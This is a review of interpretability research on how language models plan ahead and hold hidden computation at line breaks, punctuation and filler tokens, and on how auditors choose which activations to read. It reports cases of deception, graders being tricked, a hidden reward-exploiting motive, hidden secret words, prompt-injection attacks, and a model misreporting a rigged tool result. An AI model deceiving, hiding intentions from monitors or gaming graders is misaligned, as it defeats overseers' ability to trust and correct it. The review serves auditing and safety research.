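Important parts of the graph were at the line break, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. These features then contributed to the choice of "rabbit" at the end of that line.

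The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem, at one position at a time. The final word's probability changed only when they intervened at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

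The rest of the line changed too. Injecting "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, suppressing "rabbit" replaced "like" with wording that leads to "habit". One of the published lines for an injected "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the word's meaning more than the word itself.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Because the method copies the attention patterns, it can't explain why later positions attend to the line break. Injecting a feature shows that the model can use a word stored at the line break,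 but not that it normally does.

Lindsey and colleagues don't seem to report the entropy or surprisal at the line break, and neither do the later rhyme studies described below. Without those measurements, we can't tell whether a search by entropy or surprisal would miss the plan. The entropy could well be high, because the second line of a poem can open with many different words. An entropy search would then select the line break, but it would do the same in a model that hadn't planned anything.

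Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a similar example from a later model, Opus 4.6. An activation verbalizer, which describes the model's internal vectors in words, shows the model planning to end a couplet on "rabbit".

### Preparation or reuse

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguished two reasons a position might hold information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, which happens to help later too. For example, after "The chef opened the", a representation of cooking helps predict both "oven" and many words in the next sentence.

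To separate the two, the paper compared ordinary training with myopic training, in which errors at later tokens can't change the computation at earlier positions. Myopic training doesn't reward preparing information for later tokens, so any advantage of ordinary training has to come from pre-caching. Transformers learned pre-caching on an artificial task that required it. On natural language, models the size of GPT-2 did little pre-caching, but it became more important with scale.

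*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It describes linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from a single vector in Gemma 2. The maps relied more on features that help predict the next token than on pre-cached features.

Being able to read a future token from a vector is therefore weak evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many future tokens, although counting in twos requires no planning. For planning, they require an internal representation that causes the model to write the later word and also changes the words in between so that they lead up to it.

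They tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely. In cases where the model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely.

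Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar effect in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they steered a model at the question mark towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", it also switched its article from "an" to "a". Planning one word ahead therefore seems to be common. The plan affects the next-token distribution, because the article is the next token. But when the plan succeeds, the model is confident of "an", so a search for high-entropy positions would still miss this one.

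### Rhymes in other models

The evidence for plans that last a whole line is much less consistent. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the vectors at different positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, the probe predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the positions just after it, even though the rhyme was about eight tokens away.

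They then replaced the line break's vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The interval is wide, 48 to 78%, because they used only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they used it, rather than from the copy at the line break.

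Up to about layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B, replacing the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. In later layers, replacing the vector at the line break changed it instead. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced only those heads' outputs at the line break, they got 73% of the effect of replacing the whole vector.

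Maar and colleagues steered models by subtracting the average vector for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, then adding 1.5 times the difference at a single position. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

They conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes. Steering at the last word of the first line doesn't establish this, because it is much like changing the word itself, which the model can still read at the end of the second line. A different test gives better evidence. They took finished couplets, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the second line again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line had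 led up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen3. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme with about 40% accuracy. But the new wording of the second line didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach than the old wording did. The two tests may have given different results because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model completed the line, and a strongly steered model might reach the rhyme whatever came before it. Both results are also consistent with planning a few words ahead. In a minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets, a feature for a specific word appeared shortly before the word itself. For example, a feature for "night" appeared before the phrase "in the night".

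In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the steering to two attention heads, which accounted for 59 to 93% of its effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they significantly changed the next-token prediction at only a few positions, usually near the end. This is the closest that any of these studies comes to showing a plan that isn't visible in the predictions, since the rhyme was available at every word but hardly changed the predictions for most of the line.

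One apparent replication of the rhyme study had a different result. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, injected rhyme words at each position of a prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when the word was injected at the last token of the prompt, right before the model wrote the rhyme. A correction in July 2026 adds that injecting at the line break has no effect in these models. Next-token measures can detect the effect at the last token, because it changes the very next word.

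| Model | Effect of changing the vector at the line break | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line ends in the injected word in 70% of cases | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | New rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma2 9B | Slightly weaker than changing the last word | Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Almost none | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | None | Jacopin |

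Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model doesn't.

How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) measured how much a model's computation on a prompt reveals about each token it then writes. For text from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the first few tokens. For path-finding problems, it stayed comparatively high for tokens much further ahead. This makes sense if a path can fail because of its first step, while a sentence can usually be continued somehow.

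### Summaries at punctuation

A position can also store a summary of what the model has already read. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models store part of the sentiment of short texts at commas and full stops. The researchers altered the vectors at these marks and measured how much the model's answer changed. They also froze the attention patterns, because the model could otherwise have attended to other positions.

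The full stop became more important as the distance to the question grew. When the question followed immediately, changing the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase that expressed the preference. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens in between and to 1.15 with 22, so at that distance the full stop had the larger effect. The models showed this pattern without special training.

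Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on small logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then zeroed, one layer at a time, either the vectors of all full stops and question marks or the vectors of all other tokens. The punctuation vectors were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of the DeepSeek model's 24 and none of the Gemma model's.

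Part of GPT-2's result comes from the question mark, which was sufficient by itself in the last five layers. A model would gather what it needs for the answer at the end of the question anyway, so this is weak evidence about storage in the middle of a text. The researchers tested storage more directly in a second experiment. They replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a different problem, then asked about the sentence before the full stop in that other problem. The DeepSeek model's answers matched the other problem about 20% of the time at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. GPT-2 also had a peak at layer 4, and the swap had almost no effect on Gemma.

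Low-content tokens therefore store useful information in some models and tasks, but not in all. On competition maths, for example, patched newlines recovered almost none of the accuracy. Where punctuation does store information, it affects the answer only through its internal vector while the mark stays the same, unlike at the forks at brackets and commas, where the choice of mark changed the answer.

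Neither study appears to measure surprisal or entropy. A full stop is often easy to predict, but the word after it usually isn't, because a new sentence can begin in many ways. A search for tokens with high next-token entropy may therefore pick up many full stops for reasons unrelated to what they store. It would be more likely to miss a comma in the middle of a predictable list.

### Computation at filler tokens

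Researchers sometimes put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 50, between a question and its answer. These tokens give the model no new information, but the model runs all its layers at each extra position.

Filler can't fully replace written reasoning. When a model writes down an intermediate result, the result enters the first layer as a new token, and all the layers can build on it. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so a result from a late layer can pass only to the few layers above it. More dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) states this limit formally, saying that long enough written reasoning can take a transformer beyond TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, but even a polynomial number of filler tokens can't.

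*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises early work in which models needed special training to benefit from filler. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* then raised small transformers from low to perfect accuracy on certain tasks, but had to train them on written reasoning for those tasks, with steps that could run in parallel. Goyal and colleagues found gains when they included pause tokens throughout pre-training, but mixed results when they added them only during fine-tuning.

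Recent large models benefit from filler tokens without any such training. Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that combine three facts. Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two models with public weights when they gave the models only five worked examples that contained filler.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
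|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Find a letter in a name the model must recall | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Not every model of this size benefits. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to process the question.

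The logit lens shows some of what happens at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

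To test whether the answer depends on these vectors, Brauer and colleagues copied what attention had stored at the dots in a source problem into the dots of another problem. With 100 dots and one fact to recall, the source problem's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer outright in 13% of cases. With two facts and 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 50. The other 38 positions had little effect, although every position contained the same text.

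Filler tokens are the clearest case of important computation at tokens with almost no surprisal. After twenty dots in a familiar format, the next dot is almost certain, and the next number in a count is just as predictable. The experiment with scrambled filler is evidence against the claim that surprising tokens mark the useful computation. Letters or numbers in random order are much harder to predict, but on the one-fact task, accuracy with them levelled off about 10 percentage points lower than with predictable filler.

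A shift in predictions between layers might mark these tokens better than surprisal does, because the middle layers' predictions could contain the hidden numbers while the final prediction is a dot. But the lens results for addition cover only number tokens, so the hidden number may still rank far below the dot in the full distribution.

In most of these experiments, the researchers inserted the filler themselves. In one, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler when told not to reason in words. It complied in 71% of attempts, and in those, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. All the tasks have intermediate results that fit in a single word or number, so those results are unusually easy to find. The experiments don't show how often models do similar work at the predictable words of an ordinary chain of thought.

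### Answers settled before the reasoning

In a chain of thought, the plan that matters most is the final answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on an answer to multiple-choice questions. They compared three methods:

- A probe predicted the final answer from the internal vectors up to a given point.
- A prompt interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
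- A second language model read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The benchmarks differed very clearly in DeepSeek-R1 and less so in GPT-OSS-120B.

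For 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the response. If one of four options has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, the remaining uncertainty is 0.63 bits. If the probe's confidence is accurate, the chain rule for forks implies that all the tokens in the response together carry at most 0.63 bits of information about the answer on average.

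Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred in 2.0% of the steps in these confident responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. But the researchers found no reliable link between the timing of such steps and the timing of changes in the probe's prediction. Reconsiderations tended to follow a change in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses and to precede one in GPT-OSS-120B's, and the results varied with the size of the window. A "wait" is therefore better evidence that a response involved real uncertainty than that the model changed its answer at that point.

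The probe had to combine vectors from many positions. Probes that used a single token's vector performed near chance, which suggests that no one position reliably holds the answer. This is a problem for any method that studies only a few tokens, whether or not it selects them by entropy.

An early prediction also doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. A model may lean towards an answer from the start and still need the reasoning to check it, and a probe may read information that the model doesn't use to decide. Stopping early gives some evidence on whether the model needs the rest of its reasoning. When Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens, so most of the later text wasn't needed for those questions.

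In other tasks, models decide later. In a five-day course project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz gave invented criminal cases to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and asked it for a verdict after each sentence of its reasoning. The verdict often changed late. In a drugs case, a sentence about the large quantity moved the model sharply towards "guilty", and the next sentence, about the defendant's claim that heused the scale for dieting, moved it back. Here the model's leaning changed with the text, so a search for influential sentences could find some.

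Uncertainty may still help locate the last point where an answer can change, since Zur and colleagues found that a model was easiest to steer where it was most uncertain. But the computation that made the answer likely may have happened earlier.

### If long plans are rare

A defender of per-token measures can reply that plans over many tokens are too rare to matter. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text to predict later tokens from a single vector, the probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in their largest model. Rhymes and filler tasks are also unusual, because they either require preparation or leave the model nowhere else to compute. If most plans reach only one or two words ahead, searching the neighbours of each high-scoring token too would find many of them.

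The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because Ma and Rui trained a simple linear probe on 1,000 texts and averaged its score over all positions. A plan at one position in a hundred would hardly have changed that average. The negative results also come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and several of the studies found that planning increases with model size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could increase it further. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas in pre-training it is given the correct previous words at every step, even if it prepared badly for the sentence.

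Two experiments would do much to settle the question. The first would compare Gemma-3-27B, which uses the rhyme at the line break, with Qwen3-32B, which holds it there but doesn't use it. A researcher could measure surprisal, entropy and each kind of shift at every position in the same couplets. If the line break ranks the same in both models, these measures can't detect the plan. If it ranks higher in Gemma, they may detect something about planning.

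The second would measure how common such positions are in ordinary reasoning. A researcher could choose positions at random from those with the lowest entropy, replace the vector at each with one from a run that continues differently, and count how often the text changes ten or more tokens later while the next-token distribution stays the same. They could then compare this with the same count at high-entropy positions. If these delayed changes almost never occur at low-entropy positions, a search by entropy loses little by skipping them. If they are about as common there as elsewhere, the search discards many of the positions where a model prepares what it will write. The test would have to include models trained with reinforcement learning on long problems, since that training most rewards planning ahead.

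## Choosing which activations to read in an audit

Auditors often look for things a model hasn't written down, such as a secret it is withholding or a suspicion that it is being tested. If models can store plans at line breaks and intermediate results at dots, an auditor has to read the internal vectors at such positions. Activation verbalizers translate these vectors into ordinary language, but they are too slow to cover a whole transcript, so the auditor has to choose where to use them.

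### How a verbalizer learns

Nobody knows exactly what a given vector represents, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by training two models together. The verbalizer turns a vector into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. A description counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the original vector from it. The training has three steps:

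1. Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector in place of one of its input tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from.
2. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle layer's vector as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the vector at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.
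3. The verbalizer then practises on new vectors by reinforcement learning. Its reward is higher the smaller the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the error from always guessing the average vector. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished verbalizers for three Claude models.

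The reward doesn't require a description to be true. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for repeated claims, which means describing more positions.

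Describing all 5,000 positions of a long chain of thought would take 650,000 generated tokens, at about 130 tokens per description. The verbalizers for Claude generate about 500 tokens per description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Thirteen signals and a judge

To find out which positions are worth describing, Torrielli and colleagues described all of them. They generated 4,705,657 explanations for four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The transcripts came from four datasets:

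- **OpenPromptInjection** hides an attacker's instruction in data the model has to process.
- **Tensor Trust** contains attempts by people to hijack a model that guards an access code.
- **Liars' Bench** contains honest and deceptive replies. It covers only the two largest models, so there are 14 combinations of model and dataset.
- **The taboo models** are copies of the four models, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it.

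A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read each explanation without the transcript and answered a yes-or-no question about the threat. For Liars' Bench, the question was whether the explanation indicated that the model was being deceptive. A position counted as relevant if the judge answered yes.

The researchers then tested how well thirteen signals predicted these answers. Four come from the next-token distribution: surprisal, entropy, varentropy and the shift between adjacent positions. Four describe where the model's attention goes, and five are properties of the internal vectors, such as how far a vector is from the one before it. The researchers did not test the logit-lens shift between layers.

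Each signal was evaluated by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the signal is higher at a randomly chosen relevant position than at a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the signal is 5 and 2 at two relevant positions, and 4 and 1 at two irrelevant ones. The relevant position has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Reversing the ranking would give 0.25, and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

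The table shows the range of AUROC across models. The last column is for a ranker that uses only the layout of the conversation.

| Dataset | Relevant positions | Surprisal | Entropy | Shift between adjacent positions | Chat structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 13–25% | 0.50–0.51 | 0.37–0.45 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Tensor Trust | 68–86% | 0.52–0.63 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.65–0.74 |
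| Liars' Bench | 1–2% | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Taboo models | 16–30% | 0.49–0.57 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.40–0.52 | 0.83–0.90 |

The strongest signal came from the internal vectors in 11 of the 14 combinations and from attention in the other three, never from the next-token distribution. A next-token signal came closest with Gemma-3-27B on Liars' Bench, where varentropy reached 0.712 and the best attention signal, with its ranking reversed, reached 0.717.

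With each signal read in its better direction, surprisal averaged 0.546, the shift between adjacent positions 0.572 and entropy 0.585. The signal with the highest average, 0.647, was the share of a vector's squared length that comes from a few unusually large coordinates. The researchers also tried 234 weighted pairs of signals. The best pair beat the best single signal in every combination, but no winning pair included a measure of the next-token distribution.

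Distribution shift between adjacent positions was the least consistent of the more familiar measures. Relevant positions had larger shifts than irrelevant ones on Tensor Trust and smaller shifts on Liars' Bench, and the direction varied by model on the other two datasets. Torrielli and colleagues equate this shift with Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs, but the two can differ, as in the coin-toss text.

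### Why the direction reverses

Entropy was the only signal whose direction was the same across models within every dataset. Relevant positions had low entropy on OpenPromptInjection and high entropy on the other three datasets. Torrielli and colleagues' explanation is that an injected instruction is fluent and easy to predict, while a model withholding a word is uncertain at the point where the word would go.

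An auditor who ranked positions by entropy in the wrong direction would do worse than one who chose positions at random. For Qwen2.5-7B on OpenPromptInjection, ranking from highest to lowest entropy gives an AUROC of 0.37, and ranking from lowest to highest gives 0.63.

The explanation is plausible for the taboo models but incomplete for injected instructions. Tensor Trust also consists of injection attacks, yet its relevant positions had high entropy. The two sets of labels may not be comparable, because a model that only obeyed its instruction to protect the access code could also meet the judge's criterion for Tensor Trust.

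The surprisal results on OpenPromptInjection also don't fit well with the idea that the injected text is easy to predict. Its tokens should then have low surprisal, but surprisal was at chance. The paper's formula for surprisal may be responsible, because taken literally it describes the wrong token. If the code follows the formula, we can learn little about ordinary surprisal from the study. The code is public, so this should be easy to check.

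An auditor needs labelled explanations for a threat to find the right direction, but has none if they don't know what the model is hiding. Taking the direction from other models worked only sometimes. When the researchers chose a pair of signals and their directions without the audited model's labels, the average AUROC within a transcript was 0.80 on OpenPromptInjection but 0.47 on Liars' Bench, slightly below chance.

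### Choosing by chat structure

The layout of the conversation was a better guide. Torrielli and colleagues trained a logistic regression on who wrote the token, which part of the conversation it belongs to, and how far along it is. The regression ranks tokens without a forward pass, and it beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations.

The comparison with single signals somewhat favours the ranker, because the regression fits a weight for every feature, while a single signal has only its direction fitted. But the ranker also did better than the signal pairs. In the ten combinations where relevant positions were rare, 49% of the explanations were relevant when the ranker chose eight positions per transcript, compared with 39% for the pairs and 19% for random choice.

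AUROC can be misleading when an auditor can explain only a few positions. In seven of those ten combinations, the strongest signal's top-ranked position was not relevant in any transcript. Some of these signals are highest at the first token or at delimiters, where a few coordinates of the vector are always very large. Ranking one irrelevant position first among hundreds hardly affects AUROC, but an auditor who can explain only one position would choose that one. The researchers don't report this test for surprisal or entropy.

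They also measured how often an audit that reads only 5% of positions would find at least one relevant explanation. The table gives this rate as a share of the rate from reading every position.

| Dataset | Chosen by chat structure | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Taboo models | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% |
| Liars' Bench | 81.3% | not stated |

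Reading 5% of positions kept at least 95.8% of the success rate on three datasets, though on Tensor Trust any choice of positions would have worked. Requiring three relevant explanations instead of one lowered the share kept to 78.5% on OpenPromptInjection and 56.8% on the taboo models. The taboo transcripts average 55 to 90 positions, so reading 5% gives about three or four explanations, nearly all of which would have to be relevant.

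Some of the most useful positions are in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. On Liars' Bench, explanations at these markers were relevant about four times as often as in the preceding text for Gemma-3-27B and twice as often for Llama-3.3-70B. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model with a hidden motive to exploit flaws in its reward system, descriptions mentioned the motive most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This marker is the same in every conversation, so its surprisal can't distinguish a model with a hidden motive from one without.

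Chat structure may be less useful in other audits, because each of these datasets puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. In the transcript of an agent that works for hours and reads many files, a threat has no such fixed place. The signals also contain some information that chat structure lacks. When the researchers compared only positions with the same role and a similar place in the transcript, surprisal averaged 0.581 and entropy 0.607, slightly higher than before. They didn't test whether adding the signals would improve the structure ranker.

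### What the judge's label measures

An explanation counts as relevant if it mentions the threat, but a relevant explanation doesn't show that the position influenced the model's behaviour. Showing that would require activation patching, which this study didn't use.

An explanation can also be relevant simply because the text it was read from is relevant. On OpenPromptInjection, positions inside the attacker's text were 13 to 66 times as likely to be relevant as other positions in the same message, and the effect was largest for attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions. On Liars' Bench, two thirds of the relevant positions for Llama-3.3-70B were in system messages, and most were in transcripts where the system message told the model to lie. An auditor could find those instructions by reading the prompt. More generally, *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey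 Privileged Information?* finds that verbalization methods can succeed on earlier benchmarks without access to the internals of the model they describe.

The taboo models provide the best evidence against this objection. The secret word appears in only 3 of the 384 transcripts, and copies trained on different words received the same prompts. Where the text was identical, 12 to 25% of explanations named the copy's own word, while at most 2.8% named another copy's word. The verbalizer must have got the word from the vectors. On this dataset, which is the clearest test of hidden information, surprisal performed close to chance and entropy only slightly better.

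The study used one judge, without human review, and fairly short transcripts, with medians of 74 to 264 positions. It also read only one layer per model, about two thirds of the way up. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, a verbalizer for a layer just before the midpoint revealed the motive, while one for a layer two thirds of the way up revealed only specific behaviours it caused.

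### Even spacing, the last position and averages

Most audits so far have used simpler rules to choose positions. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* (Bowkis and Africa, 2026) tested whether models notice cheating that they don't report. The models read transcripts of coding agents, some of which had tricked the grader instead of doing the task. At eight evenly spaced positions, the descriptions of the activations were mostly about the local text format, such as command-line output, and could be almost identical for an honest run and a cheating one. A trained classifier still extracted useful information from them on one of three datasets. Choosing positions by attention was no better than even spacing.

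Asking the model whether the agent had cheated, then describing the vector at its yes-or-no answer, worked at least as well and needed far fewer positions. The question makes the model gather the evidence at a known position. But it may also lead the model to a conclusion it hadn't reached while reading, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model had detected earlier. A classifier that read the model's written chain of thought caught more of the missed cheating than one that read the descriptions.

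Random sampling can miss a brief thought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description mentioned it. If 1% of positions in a response reveal awareness, 50 random positions will miss all of them about 60% of the time. In a scenario where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, this method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. Better selection might not have helped, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the written statement didn't mention a test.

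When a model has to answer a question immediately, researchers often describe only the activation at the last token before the answer. This works for a calculation the model has to finish by then, but it can miss what happens at the answer itself. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that was actually 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The activation descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

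An auditor can also average the vectors in a stretch of text and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Averaging 16 positions requires one description instead of 16. It preserves the full strength of anything present at all 16 positions but reduces anything present at only one to a sixteenth of its strength.

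Averaging activations over more positions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Secret words appeared mostly in descriptions of activations at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider averages made them harder to recover. When the model had invented a fact, descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal it, and wider averages helped until they extended beyond the passage. Training the verbalizer partly on averages made it better at recovering secret words from wide stretches. Averaging avoids the need to rank positions, but the best width depends on the threat, as does the choice between high-entropy and low-entropy positions.

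### Surprise and entropy inside the model

An auditor calculates surprisal and entropy from the model's output, but the model also represents both internally. G. and Lindsey grouped the vectors at layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B by the surprisal of the latest token and, separately, by the entropy of the next prediction. The group averages formed ordered curves, so an auditor can read both quantities from the vectors.

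Of the two representations, only the one for surprise had much effect on the output. Pushing the vectors along the entropy curve, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the model's actual entropy by just 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. Pushing them along the surprise curve changed the actual entropy by roughly as much as that curve would suggest. A probe for entropy would therefore only estimate a number the auditor can already calculate exactly. The representation of surprise is more informative because it shows that an unexpected token changes how the model processes what follows.

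To measure this effect without editing the vectors, G. and Lindsey added different tokens to the same text. If H is the entropy before the token, S is the token's surprisal and ΔH is the resulting change in entropy, then approximately

ΔH/H = a·(S − H)/H + β.

The slope a was similar in all conditions. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. So the same surprisal can precede different changes in entropy in different formats, which is another reason not to compare raw values across a whole transcript.

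A probe for surprise that was trained on one kind of text might also fail on another. The directions that represented surprise and entropy in the model's own replies were nearly unrelated to those in replies written by another model, even in the same chat format.

Entropy can also reveal a departure from a plan. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the post-trained model usually settled on the same food before writing its first word. G. and Lindsey then started its reply with a different food, such as haggis. The model's average entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the user had asked about that food, and this held for all eight subjects they tried. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

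But the planned topic itself was stored elsewhere, at the user's message. When the researchers asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its reply, it often correctly said that someone had. They then replaced what attention reads at the user's message with the version from a prompt that did ask for the inserted topic. The probability of the verdict "prefilled", which had been between 0.56 and 0.99, fell below 0.01 in four of five subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the reply was complete.

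The part of this change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict when applied alone, while the rest reproduced the full effect. An auditor could therefore use raised entropy to detect that a reply had departed from the model's plan, but would have to read the vectors at the user's message to find out what the plan was.
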